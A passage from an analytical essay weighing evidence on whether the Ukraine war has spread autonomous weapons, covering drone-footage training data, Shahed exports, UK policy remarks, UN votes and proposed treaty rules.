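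Raw footage is of limited use for training software to recognise targets until someone has marked what it shows. The more valuable part is therefore probably the library of over five million annotated videos that Kramer describes, some of which show people running or hiding as drones close in. Companies that train models on the data must give Ukraine the results, and about 20 had expressed interest by the time of his article. The arrangement could clearly spread autonomous weapons, which makes it a rather odd policy for a minister who compares them to nuclear weapons, but the companies' interest does not show that another army has such a weapon yet.

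The evidence on Russian exports is thinner. Defense One's *‘It’s drones fighting drones’* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent hundreds of counter-drone experts to help the United States and four Gulf states defend themselves against "Iranian and Russian Shahed drones". This suggests that Russian versions of the Iranian design have reached the Middle East. But a standard Shahed flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so its arrival shows that long-range attack drones are spreading and is little evidence about the spread of weapons that choose their own targets.

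Britain is one example of how the war may affect policy. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine War Is Rewriting Warfare With AI, Drones, and Robots* that in February 2026 the British armed forces minister, Al Carns, said the war had produced "huge lessons for us within the UK". Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that Carns has also suggested there might be exceptional circumstances for removing people from targeting decisions. That suggestion is far from a change in policy, and the government still says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

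None of this shows that the war caused the spread, since states were developing these weapons well before 2022. The number of countries making loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack a target, rose from fewer than ten in 2017 to about two dozen by mid-2022. Russia's full-scale invasion was only a few months old by then, so it can't explain most of that growth. Most makers say that a person must authorise each strike, but outsiders can rarely check this. According to Peace News, public knowledge of the Russian KYB-BLA's autonomy is vague and rests on the manufacturer's claims.

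A more defensible claim is that the war has sped up the spread of autonomous weapons. Samuel Bendett says so in his International Policy Digest interview, and the Australian Army Research Centre calls the war an "unparalleled source of operational evidence" for defence planners worldwide. A stronger claim would require evidence that countries changed policy after 2022 and cited Ukraine as the reason, or that a particular weapon abroad drew on Ukrainian data, designs or combat tests. The models from the footage programme may eventually make it possible to trace a weapon in this way.

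In November 2025, 156 states, about four-fifths of the UN's members, voted for a General Assembly resolution drawing attention to the "serious challenges and concerns" that autonomous weapons raise. Schwarz and Dorsey, a political theorist and a legal scholar writing in Asia Times, think a binding agreement is possible even if some states resist it. Some of the proposals they describe would ban systems that target people directly or are too unpredictable for anyone to control meaningfully, and would strictly regulate the rest. Under such rules, a drone built to hunt soldiers would be illegal and Octopus would probably be legal. The Hornet's legality would be much disputed because it targets trucks with people in them.

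Searches turned up no account of how the 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons ended, so the 2025 vote is the latest firm evidence of what governments want. The vote isn't binding, and governments might leave even a treaty if they faced a serious threat. In October 2025 Miron and Thornton wrote in The Conversation about European countries turning to landmines as a barrier against Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines in calmer times, and all five decided that year to leave it.
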